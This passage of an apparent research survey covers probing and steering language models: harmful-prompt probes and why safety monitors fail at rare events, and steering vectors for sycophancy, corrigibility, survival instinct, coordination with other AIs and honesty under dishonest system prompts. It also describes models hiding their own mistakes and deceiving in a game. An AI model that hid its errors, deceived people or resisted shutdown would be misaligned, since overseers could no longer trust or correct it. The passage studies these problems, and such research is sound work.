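David and Fomin used 13 datasets, nine of them with malicious prompts, and always tested on a dataset left out of training. The added instruction raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.032 on Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.006 on Qwen3.5 9B, where it was already close to the maximum. On Llama, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the probe caught 45 percent of HarmBench prompts, up from 24 percent.

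An instruction that named the classes only "A" and "B" raised AUROC nearly as much as one that named the real classes, with average gains of 0.036 on Llama and 0.027 on Gemma. Asking the model to classify at all seems to make its activations easier to separate. But at the strict threshold, naming the real classes raised Llama's average detection rate by 20 points, while the "A/B" version lowered it by 8.

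These results also show that an AUROC already near its maximum can hide an improvement. On AdvBench, Llama's detection rate at 1 percent false positives rose from 78 to 94 percent, but its AUROC rose only from 0.983 to 0.996, which looks marginal beside the gain on HarmBench.

These results also qualify the collapse reported in *False Sense of Security*. Even without the instruction, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, meaning it scored a random HarmBench prompt above a random harmless one 81 percent of the time. In Fomin's earlier test, a probe on the same Llama model caught only 43 percent of HarmBench at the default threshold. Some of the signal evidently carries over to new data even when the threshold is poorly set. But a probe that misses more than half of HarmBench is not a dependable safeguard. The 13 datasets also include neither XSTest nor harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, and David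 and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

### Rare events

Half the items in a typical sentiment dataset are positive, whereas the events that a safety monitor looks for may be very rare. Suppose that one item in 10,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 95 percent of bad items and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. Among a million items:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 95 of them.
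- 999,900 are good, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.

The detector raises 50,090 alarms, of which 95 (0.19 percent) are real. On a balanced test set, 95 percent of its alarms would be real.

For half the alarms to be real at this detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A small benchmark can't confirm a rate that low. A detector that raised no false alarms on 436 harmless texts, half the size of SST-2's validation set, could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.7 percent. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,500 with 95 percent confidence would take about 32,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

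Some benchmarks now adjust for this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports what share of a monitor's alarms would be right if 8 percent of cases were bad, a rate based on the share of malicious requests from users. At that rate, 62 percent of the example detector's alarms would be right. No model in the benchmark both missed few bad cases and had a high enough share of correct alarms to be reliable in practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate for each type of harm by how often that type comes up in real chats, and finds that this can change which failures look most serious.

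A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth running as a first filter on production traffic. The detector in the example narrows a million items to about 50,000 and misses only five of the 100 bad ones. Whether that is useful depends on how much it costs to run a second check on those 50,000 items.

### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that doesn't rely on shortcuts may detect something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. For example, an activation could have two entries that both track sentiment, with later layers using only the first. A probe trained on the second entry would score perfectly, but changing that entry would not affect the output.

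A probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them word by word.

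A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A small neural network scored about the same on the real tags, at 97.3 percent, but reached 92.8 percent on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's.

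Random labels have to be attached to something that recurs. A film review normally appears only once, so training a probe on a random label for each review would not help it predict the label of the next one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the activation occurs, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5 7B.

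A good probe can have low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a method that looked the least selective by this measure but the most selective by other evidence. It suggests this happens because activations contain the word's identity, which may give a probe what it needs for the random task.

Control tasks help show whether the information was already in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes. Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction from a Pythia model, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. If accuracy had not changed, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have used a second copy of the same information.

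Whether a method must find information the model uses depends on the method's purpose. A filter for harmful prompts can work well with information the model ignores, as long as it still works on new prompts. Explaining why the model gave an answer requires information the model used, and a steering vector also has to act on something the model uses. The distinction is harder to apply to lie detectors, because a model may represent that a statement is false without intending to deceive.

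### What a failure on easy data is worth

Easy datasets are still useful for discarding bad methods early, because the labels are known and testing takes few resources. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used SST-2, IMDB and two other datasets to find faults in popular attribution methods.

Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. The two models in a pair gave nearly identical predictions, and the researchers compared only texts on which both models agreed. They took the top quarter of words by attribution score in each model and measured overlap by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. They then repeated the comparison between a trained model and one whose final layers were still random. The table shows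 the average overlap in percent across four datasets and four types of model.

| Attribution method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For plain gradients, it made no difference whether the second model had learned the task. SHAP did distinguish the two cases, but even its explanations of two equivalent models overlapped by only 65 percent. That overlap may be low because a review often has several words that support the same verdict, and two models may rely on different ones. The gradient result may be partly due to the untrained models keeping their pretrained layers. Still, because the task was easy, the models agreed on almost every answer, so differences in their predictions couldn't explain the differences in attribution.

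An example with invented numbers shows why such a failure can be more informative than a success. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proposed methods would work on a hard problem like deception. On an easy test, 95 percent of those 300 pass, but so do 70 percent of the 700 that wouldn't work. Of the 775 methods that pass, 285 would work on the hard problem, so passing raises a method's chance of working only from 30 to 37 percent. Of the 225 that fail, 15 would work, so failing lowers it to 7 percent.

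The asymmetry depends on good methods almost always passing, which isn't guaranteed. A test may penalise a correct answer. For example, a reader may fault an attribution method for highlighting a comma, even though the model stores sentiment there. A failure may also be specific to one version of a method. The harmful-prompt probes failed with a particular choice of training data, and David and Fomin got considerably better results from similar probes by changing the prompt.

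Stricter tests can make a success on easy data stronger evidence. In the invented example, a pass meant little because 70 percent of the bad methods passed too. If the researcher added an untrained model as a control, a dataset from another source and a causal test, and this cut that share to 20 percent, then 67 percent of the methods that passed would work on the hard problem.

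## Does steering that works on easy concepts work in open-ended generation?

A steering vector that reliably flips a sentiment label can still leave free text unchanged, shift it in the wrong direction, or make it incoherent. Several studies have tested steering in free text, and some also tested the same vectors on fixed choices. Most use contrastive activation addition or a closely related method.

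### How contrastive activation addition works

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced the method. (The conference version gives the first author's name as Rimsky.) It has five steps:

1. Collect questions with two possible answers, labelled A and B, of which one shows the behaviour. For refusal, one question asks how to plagiarise an essay without being caught. One answer gives tips and the other declines.
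2. Make two copies of each question. Add the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour to one copy, and the other letter to the other copy.
3. Run the model on both copies and store the activations at the letter, at a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
5. While the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of this average to the activations of every token after the prompt.

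The result is still a difference of means, but the two texts in each pair differ only in their last letter, so their shared topic and length largely cancel. The letters also cancel if A and B each stand for the behaviour about half the time. The remaining difference should reflect the choice of an answer that shows the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue after each letter, and it typically went on to justify the answer.

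### What the multiple-choice score measures

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. The usual score for a two-answer question is the difference between the logits of the two letters:

m = z₊ − z₋ = ln(p₊ / p₋)

This is the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the effect of steering is the change in m.

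Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 2 percent and the honest answer 98 percent, so m = −3.9. A vector that raises m by 2 has a large effect on this scale, but it raises the sycophantic answer's probability to only 13 percent. If the model always picks the more likely letter, its answer doesn't change.

The score can also fail to predict free text because it measures a single token, while a written answer may have hundreds. The question supplies both answers, so the model never has to produce the behaviour unaided. In free text, it could hedge or change the subject instead. Because m compares only two letters, it does not measure whether the model can still write a coherent paragraph.

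Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that free text is the setting that ultimately matters. They used multiple choice because success in free text is hard to measure objectively, and because earlier work had found that results in the two formats generally agree.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to closely study how steering varies between inputs. They used 40 datasets, most of them made up of questions about whether the model would say a given statement, such as one about working unobserved. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to m against strength for each input. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that input.

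For every behaviour, some inputs had a negative slope, and in several datasets steering moved the model the wrong way on nearly half the inputs. An average effect can hide this. Some of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better in some datasets when the desired answer was option A, and in others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors.

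They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions were usually easy to steer with them (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). But vectors tended to transfer less well between prompts that made the model behave differently. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

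*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) then examined what distinguishes the reliable datasets, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. The researchers found two properties of the training data that predict how well steering works.

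One predictor of how well a steering vector works is how closely the individual differences used to build it agree with their average. Vectors built from well-aligned differences had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Suppose two questions produce the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32, so the average describes neither question well.

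The other is how cleanly the vector's direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. The measure is

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along that direction. A high d′ means that the two groups barely overlap.

Both findings are correlations. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a nonlinear way. Tan and colleagues had listed other possible causes, including low-quality data and datasets that mix several behaviours. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour were quite different, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but worked about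 equally well, so a behaviour doesn't have one correct vector that a better prompt would reveal.

### From answer letters to written answers

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors in both formats on Llama 2 7B Chat. The written test mostly used held-out questions with the answer options removed. GPT-4 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. The table gives averages over 50 questions with the vector subtracted, absent and added. The multiple-choice figures are the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For survival instinct, high ratings mean the model accepts being switched off.

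| Behaviour | Multiple choice: −1 / 0 / +1 | Free text: −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Short-term reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
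| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Steering changed corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, as intended in both multiple choice and free text. It changed refusal strongly in multiple choice but not at all in free text. Panickssery and colleagues say that all seven behaviours moved in the expected direction in GPT-4's ratings, but at this steering strength the figures for refusal and for coordination with other AIs don't support that.

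The mismatch was the opposite for sycophancy. Adding the vector made the model slightly less likely to choose the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions, but it more than doubled the sycophancy of the model's written answers, from a very low level. A multiple-choice test can therefore also miss an effect on free text.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) made a stricter comparison, covering the same seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength using one set of multiple-choice questions, then kept them fixed for all later tests. The chosen setting was the one with the largest effect on behaviour among those with an acceptable capability loss. For the free-text tests, an acceptable loss was at most 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

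The multiple-choice effects held up on new questions. Across all the selected settings, the average gain in probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out ones. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the gain depended on the vector's direction and not just its size.

To test free-text generation, Raj used 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4, with the model and setting that produced it hidden.

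| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, which suggests that the disturbance itself made the answers less accurate.

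The hallucination vectors also worked on new questions from a two-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where they moved the answers as intended in seven of eight cases. The main obstacle therefore seems more likely to have been the move to free text than the content of the new questions.

The free-text averages make steering look slightly better than it is, because Raj discarded 12 of the 288 sets of answers. Each discarded set had at least one answer that had not ended by the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with refusal steered down and five with hallucination steered up.

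The capability limits also did not prevent losses in abilities they didn't measure. Average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points, though each test used only 64 problems and the decline was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

### Vectors built from written answers

The refusal and hallucination vectors may have failed in free text partly because they came from answer letters. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, come from written answers instead. The researcher only has to describe a trait, such as sycophancy. A strong language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait and questions that might elicit it. The model under study answers the questions with each kind of instruction, and a judge discards answers that don't fit the instruction. The vector is the difference between the average activations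 for the two groups of answers, taken over all the tokens in each answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a way to monitor and control a model's character without retraining. For example, a developer could subtract the vector for an unwanted trait that fine-tuning introduced.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 rating the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, 67.1 for social types such as pirates and vegans, and 51.4 for impressions of public figures such as Marie Curie. Prompting the same model scored 89.1 for public figures, so the model had the necessary knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition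 but has trouble supplying the facts that a particular identity requires.

The hallucination score rose by more than 60 points relative to prompting. This seems to contradict Raj's result, but a higher score alone doesn't show that the vector controls hallucination specifically. In Raj's experiment, adding and subtracting the vector both increased hallucination, so a convincing test would also need to show that subtracting it makes the answers more accurate.

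Steered responses were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44, compared with about 80. These averages overstate the harm from a well-chosen strength, because they include trials at strengths far above the best one. Expression of the trait usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased.

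Bas and Novak also found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples didn't predict success (r = −0.05). This doesn't directly contradict Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, whose d′ divides the gap by the spread within each group. A wide gap helps little if the two groups still overlap. Braun and colleagues also measured the change that steering caused, whereas Bas and Novak measured the final trait score, which can be high because the model already had the trait. Still, a predictor found in multiple-choice data may not work for free text.

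### Emails and summaries

Even vectors built from free text may not work on other kinds of writing. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built persona vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used short prompts, such as a question about what makes a good cup of coffee. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it best while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then applied the same settings to 125 summarization tasks and 100 email tasks.

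On the short prompts, the traits that worked best in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions and the third person were among the worst. The successful traits mostly affect the whole text and resemble styles these models already use. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the method adds the same vector to every token.

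Many traits became much weaker in the emails, and even more did in the summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the weakest traits on short prompts, became much stronger. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture task-specific aspects of a trait. The scoring may also explain some of the difference, because GPT-4.1-mini judged the short answers on one scale and GPT-4o judged the longer texts on another. Trait expression and coherence fell as the researchers combined more vectors, up to four at a time.

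Steering sentiment worked better in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, where Braun and colleagues steered summaries of chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They tested thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 documents per setting. The steering vectors could control sentiment, topic and readability across all the datasets and model sizes, according to automatic measures.

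Without steering, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average sentiment score on news articles was −0.08. It fell to −0.30 at a steering strength of −1 and to −0.55 at −2, and rose to 0.20 at 1 and to 0.79 at 2. Toxicity stayed at zero up to a strength of 1 and reached only 0.10 at 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training that taught the models to avoid toxic text.

As steering grew stronger, the model first made up facts in its summaries to fit the requested property, then began repeating words associated with that property. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability. This makes sense, because without changing the facts, a writer can simplify a report of a factory closure but can't easily make it cheerful. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, overlap with reference summaries stayed stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. For toxicity,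 overlap fell substantially above a strength of 1, before much toxic content had appeared.

### Broad targets and exact words

"Positive sentiment" is a broad target because a model can express it in many ways. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests whether steering also works for narrower targets. It covers sentiment, personality and features of language, each at three levels of detail. For sentiment, one level 1 target is an enthusiastic tone, the corresponding level 2 target is celebratory emphasis, and the level 3 target is the use of the word "hooray". Each domain has eight targets per level, with 30 test questions for each target.

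The models wrote open-ended answers, and GPT-4.1-mini scored from 0 to 4 how well each answer expressed the target. The table shows scores averaged across Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained vector comes from RePS, which learns it from pairs of matching and non-matching answers.

| Domain | Level | No steering | Difference of means | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | 1.12 | 2.62 | 3.02 |
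| Sentiment | 2 | 0.97 | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| Personality | 1 | 0.41 | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| Personality | 2 | 0.76 | 3.01 | 3.39 |
| Personality | 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
| Language features | 1 | 0.91 | 2.90 | 2.98 |
| Language features | 2 | 0.79 | 2.70 | 2.45 |
| Language features | 3 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.60 |

Broad targets are easier than exact ones. Scores are similar at levels 1 and 2, and personality even does better at level 2, but scores drop sharply at level 3, where the model has to use a particular word or phrase. Adding a vector at every token can make a whole style of wording more likely, but it's a poor way to place one word in one suitable spot. Training the vector helps, but not enough to close the gap. The models could use the required words, since they used them much more often when a prompt asked them to.

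Steering changed broad sentiment while keeping the text fluent and responsive to instructions. For level 1 sentiment, the plain difference of means averaged 2.7 on a combined score that also counts fluency and instruction-following, about the same as its score for sentiment alone. Xu and colleagues chose the strength of each vector on separate validation questions, so this result reflects careful tuning.

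### Honesty and compassion

The strongest evidence that steering can work on difficult concepts comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B while a hostile system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive.

In the honesty test, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it, and a reply that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest. In the compassion test, users write about emotionally difficult situations. Herbster and colleagues built each vector from 50 training cases, using the model's own answers under good and bad instructions. They tested the vectors on 112 new honesty scenarios and 40 new compassion prompts.

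They compared ordinary steering with two methods that leave some tokens alone. Both measure how far the activation h lies along the honesty or compassion direction, ρ = h·u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1. If ρ is above a threshold t, nothing happens. If it is below t, one method moves the activation to a fixed target s, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)u (move to target)

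h′ = h + 2α(t − ρ)u (mirror)

With t = 0, s = 3, α = 1 and an ordinary steering vector of length 4, three tokens would end up in these positions:

| Starting position | Ordinary steering | Move to target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary steering pushes even tokens already on the honest side of the threshold. The mirror method barely changes tokens near the threshold and makes large corrections only to activations far on the wrong side.

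At the best layers of Llama, all three methods raised honesty to 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence of 87 to 89. Compassion reached 71 to 78, with coherence of 87 to 95. The effects lasted through five-turn conversations for honesty and ten-turn conversations for compassion. Ordinary steering produced the most repetition, and its text became less coherent as the compassion conversations went on.

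The three methods differed most in their effect on general ability. Ordinary steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, even at the strength Herbster and colleagues selected as best, and scores collapsed at higher strengths. The mirror method preserved ability best. Moving activations to a target preserved it nearly as well, except with honesty on Llama. In that case, many activations from neutral text fell near or below the threshold, so the method kept altering text unrelated to honesty.

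The training cases included explicit instructions to be truthful or to deflect, so the vector could represent obedience to those instructions. Tests in other settings make this less likely. On the MASK honesty benchmark, the two selective methods raised Llama's score from 54 percent to 81 and 76 percent. They also raised the score of a version fine-tuned on risky financial data from 46 percent to 79 and 75 percent, using the vector from the original model.

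In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49 percent to 95 and 80 percent. But the impostors would also lose more often if steering just made them play badly, so the win rate alone is not enough to conclude that they became more honest.

### Is sentiment typical?

Steering results for sentiment are a reasonable guide to results for other properties that affect a whole text, such as formality, readability and many personality traits. Some of these are easier to steer than sentiment. On SteerEval's broadest targets, difference-of-means steering closed 52 percent of the gap between the unsteered score and the maximum for sentiment, 65 percent for language features and 67 percent for personality.

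Steering can also carry over to open-ended generation when the concept isn't visible in individual words. Sycophancy depends on what the user believes, and honesty depends on what the model represents as true, yet steering changed both as intended in free text. The honesty result came from much larger models, vectors built from written answers and more selective steering, so it doesn't show that the usual method would have worked.

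Success in steering sentiment is much weaker evidence that steering will work on refusal and toxicity. Safety training already strongly shapes how models behave in those two areas, but it does little to prevent a cheerful summary. Success with sentiment is also weak evidence that steering can control exact wording or produce roles that require particular facts. Hallucination is still unsettled, because the vectors that increased it have not been shown to reduce it reliably in free text.

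## Do interpretability methods beat simple baselines on harder tasks?

Most of the steering experiments above compare a steered model with the same model without steering. But a developer who wants more honest or more cheerful answers can also ask for them in the prompt, which takes almost no effort. An interpretability method is worth using for this purpose only if it works better than prompting.

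Interpretability methods and simple baselines both score near the ceiling on easy data, so we can't tell which is better from those scores. Either could win on a harder task, but an interpretability method's score means little without the baseline's. An AUROC of 0.80 would be impressive if a word-counting baseline scored 0.55, but disappointing if it scored 0.85.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

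*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 two-class datasets. These include SST-2 and AG News, as well as tasks chosen to be difficult, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the core results held on Llama 3.1 8B.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on SAE features. A published SAE converted the activation at a text's last token into features, and the probe used the 16 or 128 whose average values differed most between the two classes. The five comparison methods used the activations directly: logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

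Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether adding SAE probes would improve test results for a hypothetical practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and uses whichever scores best on validation data. When training data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result got slightly worse.

Plentiful data isn't where SAEs should shine, though. Their promise is that a feature may already correspond to the concept, so a probe needs less evidence to find it. The study therefore made the task harder in four ways:

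- Little data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Class imbalance: between 5 and 95 percent positive examples.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted inputs: eight datasets whose test texts differ from the training texts, for example through translation or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes did not improve performance on average when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. With noisy labels or shifted inputs, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe showed no advantage under label noise and often did worse on shifted inputs.

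In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, did this almost perfectly in English. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Its description didn't mention that it was specific to English.

Some details of the design favoured SAEs. For example, ties went to the SAE probe, and the researchers chose the SAE settings partly by test score. Offering several SAE probes at once put SAEs at a disadvantage, because it gave the practitioner more chances to pick one that does well only on validation data. But SAE probes also lost when the researchers compared the best one directly with the best baseline.

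### How many of the tasks leave room to win

The averages over all the datasets include many that are too easy to show differences between methods. The study reports results for nine kinds of probe on 46 of the datasets individually. All nine score at least 0.99 on eight of these, including spam, fake news, clickbait, AI-written text, and two topics from AG News. Logistic regression on the last token alone reaches 0.99 on 21 of the 46.

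The table shows two of the easy tasks and five hard ones. Six of the nine probes use SAE features. The attention probe uses ordinary activations from the whole text and learns how much weight to give each token.

| Task | Lowest of nine | Logistic regression, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fake news | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
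| Physical common sense | 0.541 | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| Sentence pair is neutral | 0.551 | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| Hate speech | 0.612 | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.716 | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Digestive disease | 0.501 | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The SAE column shows the best of six results, chosen after the fact, which favors SAEs. Even so, SAEs clearly lead on only one of these seven tasks.

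The hate speech row also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. The best SAE probe seems to have a solid lead over logistic regression on the last token, but the attention probe does better still. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent when the SAE probes also read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the attention probe was added to the baselines, because much of the advantage had come from reading the whole text.

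Near-perfect scores also deserve some suspicion. On each of three AG News topics, a single SAE feature reached an AUROC of about 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts, not their topic.

SAEs did help to uncover problems like this. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the feature that best separated the two was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation, which led to the discovery that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers found the same clue with logistic regression by running it over ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both methods helped to identify sentences with wrong labels. On those sentences, however, one SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

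### AxBench: 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both reading and steering on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of two layers in each model, it used 500 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of SAE features. The concepts are much more varied than the labels of a topic dataset, and include the Golden Gate Bridge and code with syntax errors.

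GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for each concept by answering ordinary instructions with responses that included the concept. Gemma's answers to other instructions served as negative examples. Each method could train on 144 examples per concept and was tested on detecting the concept in about 72 more. The test examples included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might discuss a savings bank.

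To test steering, the researchers had the model answer general instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (c), for addressing the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent text about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0. An answer rated 2 on everything scores 2, and one that expresses the concept only partly but is otherwise faultless scores 1.5. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

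The table gives averages over both models. LoRA and LoReFT need fewer resources than full fine-tuning because they train only a small number of added parameters. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
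| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature named for the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |

Detection looks like another easy test. A word-count baseline scores within 0.03 of the best method, much as it did on harmful prompts. Wu and colleagues say this baseline exploits regularities in machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a detector may score higher by recognising which model wrote the text. Even so, the two feature attribution methods scored below 0.5, the score for random guessing, although people don't normally use them to detect concepts in text.

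Steering separates the methods far more than detection does. A linear probe is among the best detectors but is nearly useless for steering. Using labelled data to choose an SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Difference of means, which SteerEval found effective for an enthusiastic tone, averages only 0.24 out of 2 on these narrower concepts. It beat the SAE on 59 percent of concepts, with ties counted as half. Prompting beat the SAE on 94 percent, but its average score is below half of the maximum, so AxBench is far from saturated as a steering test.

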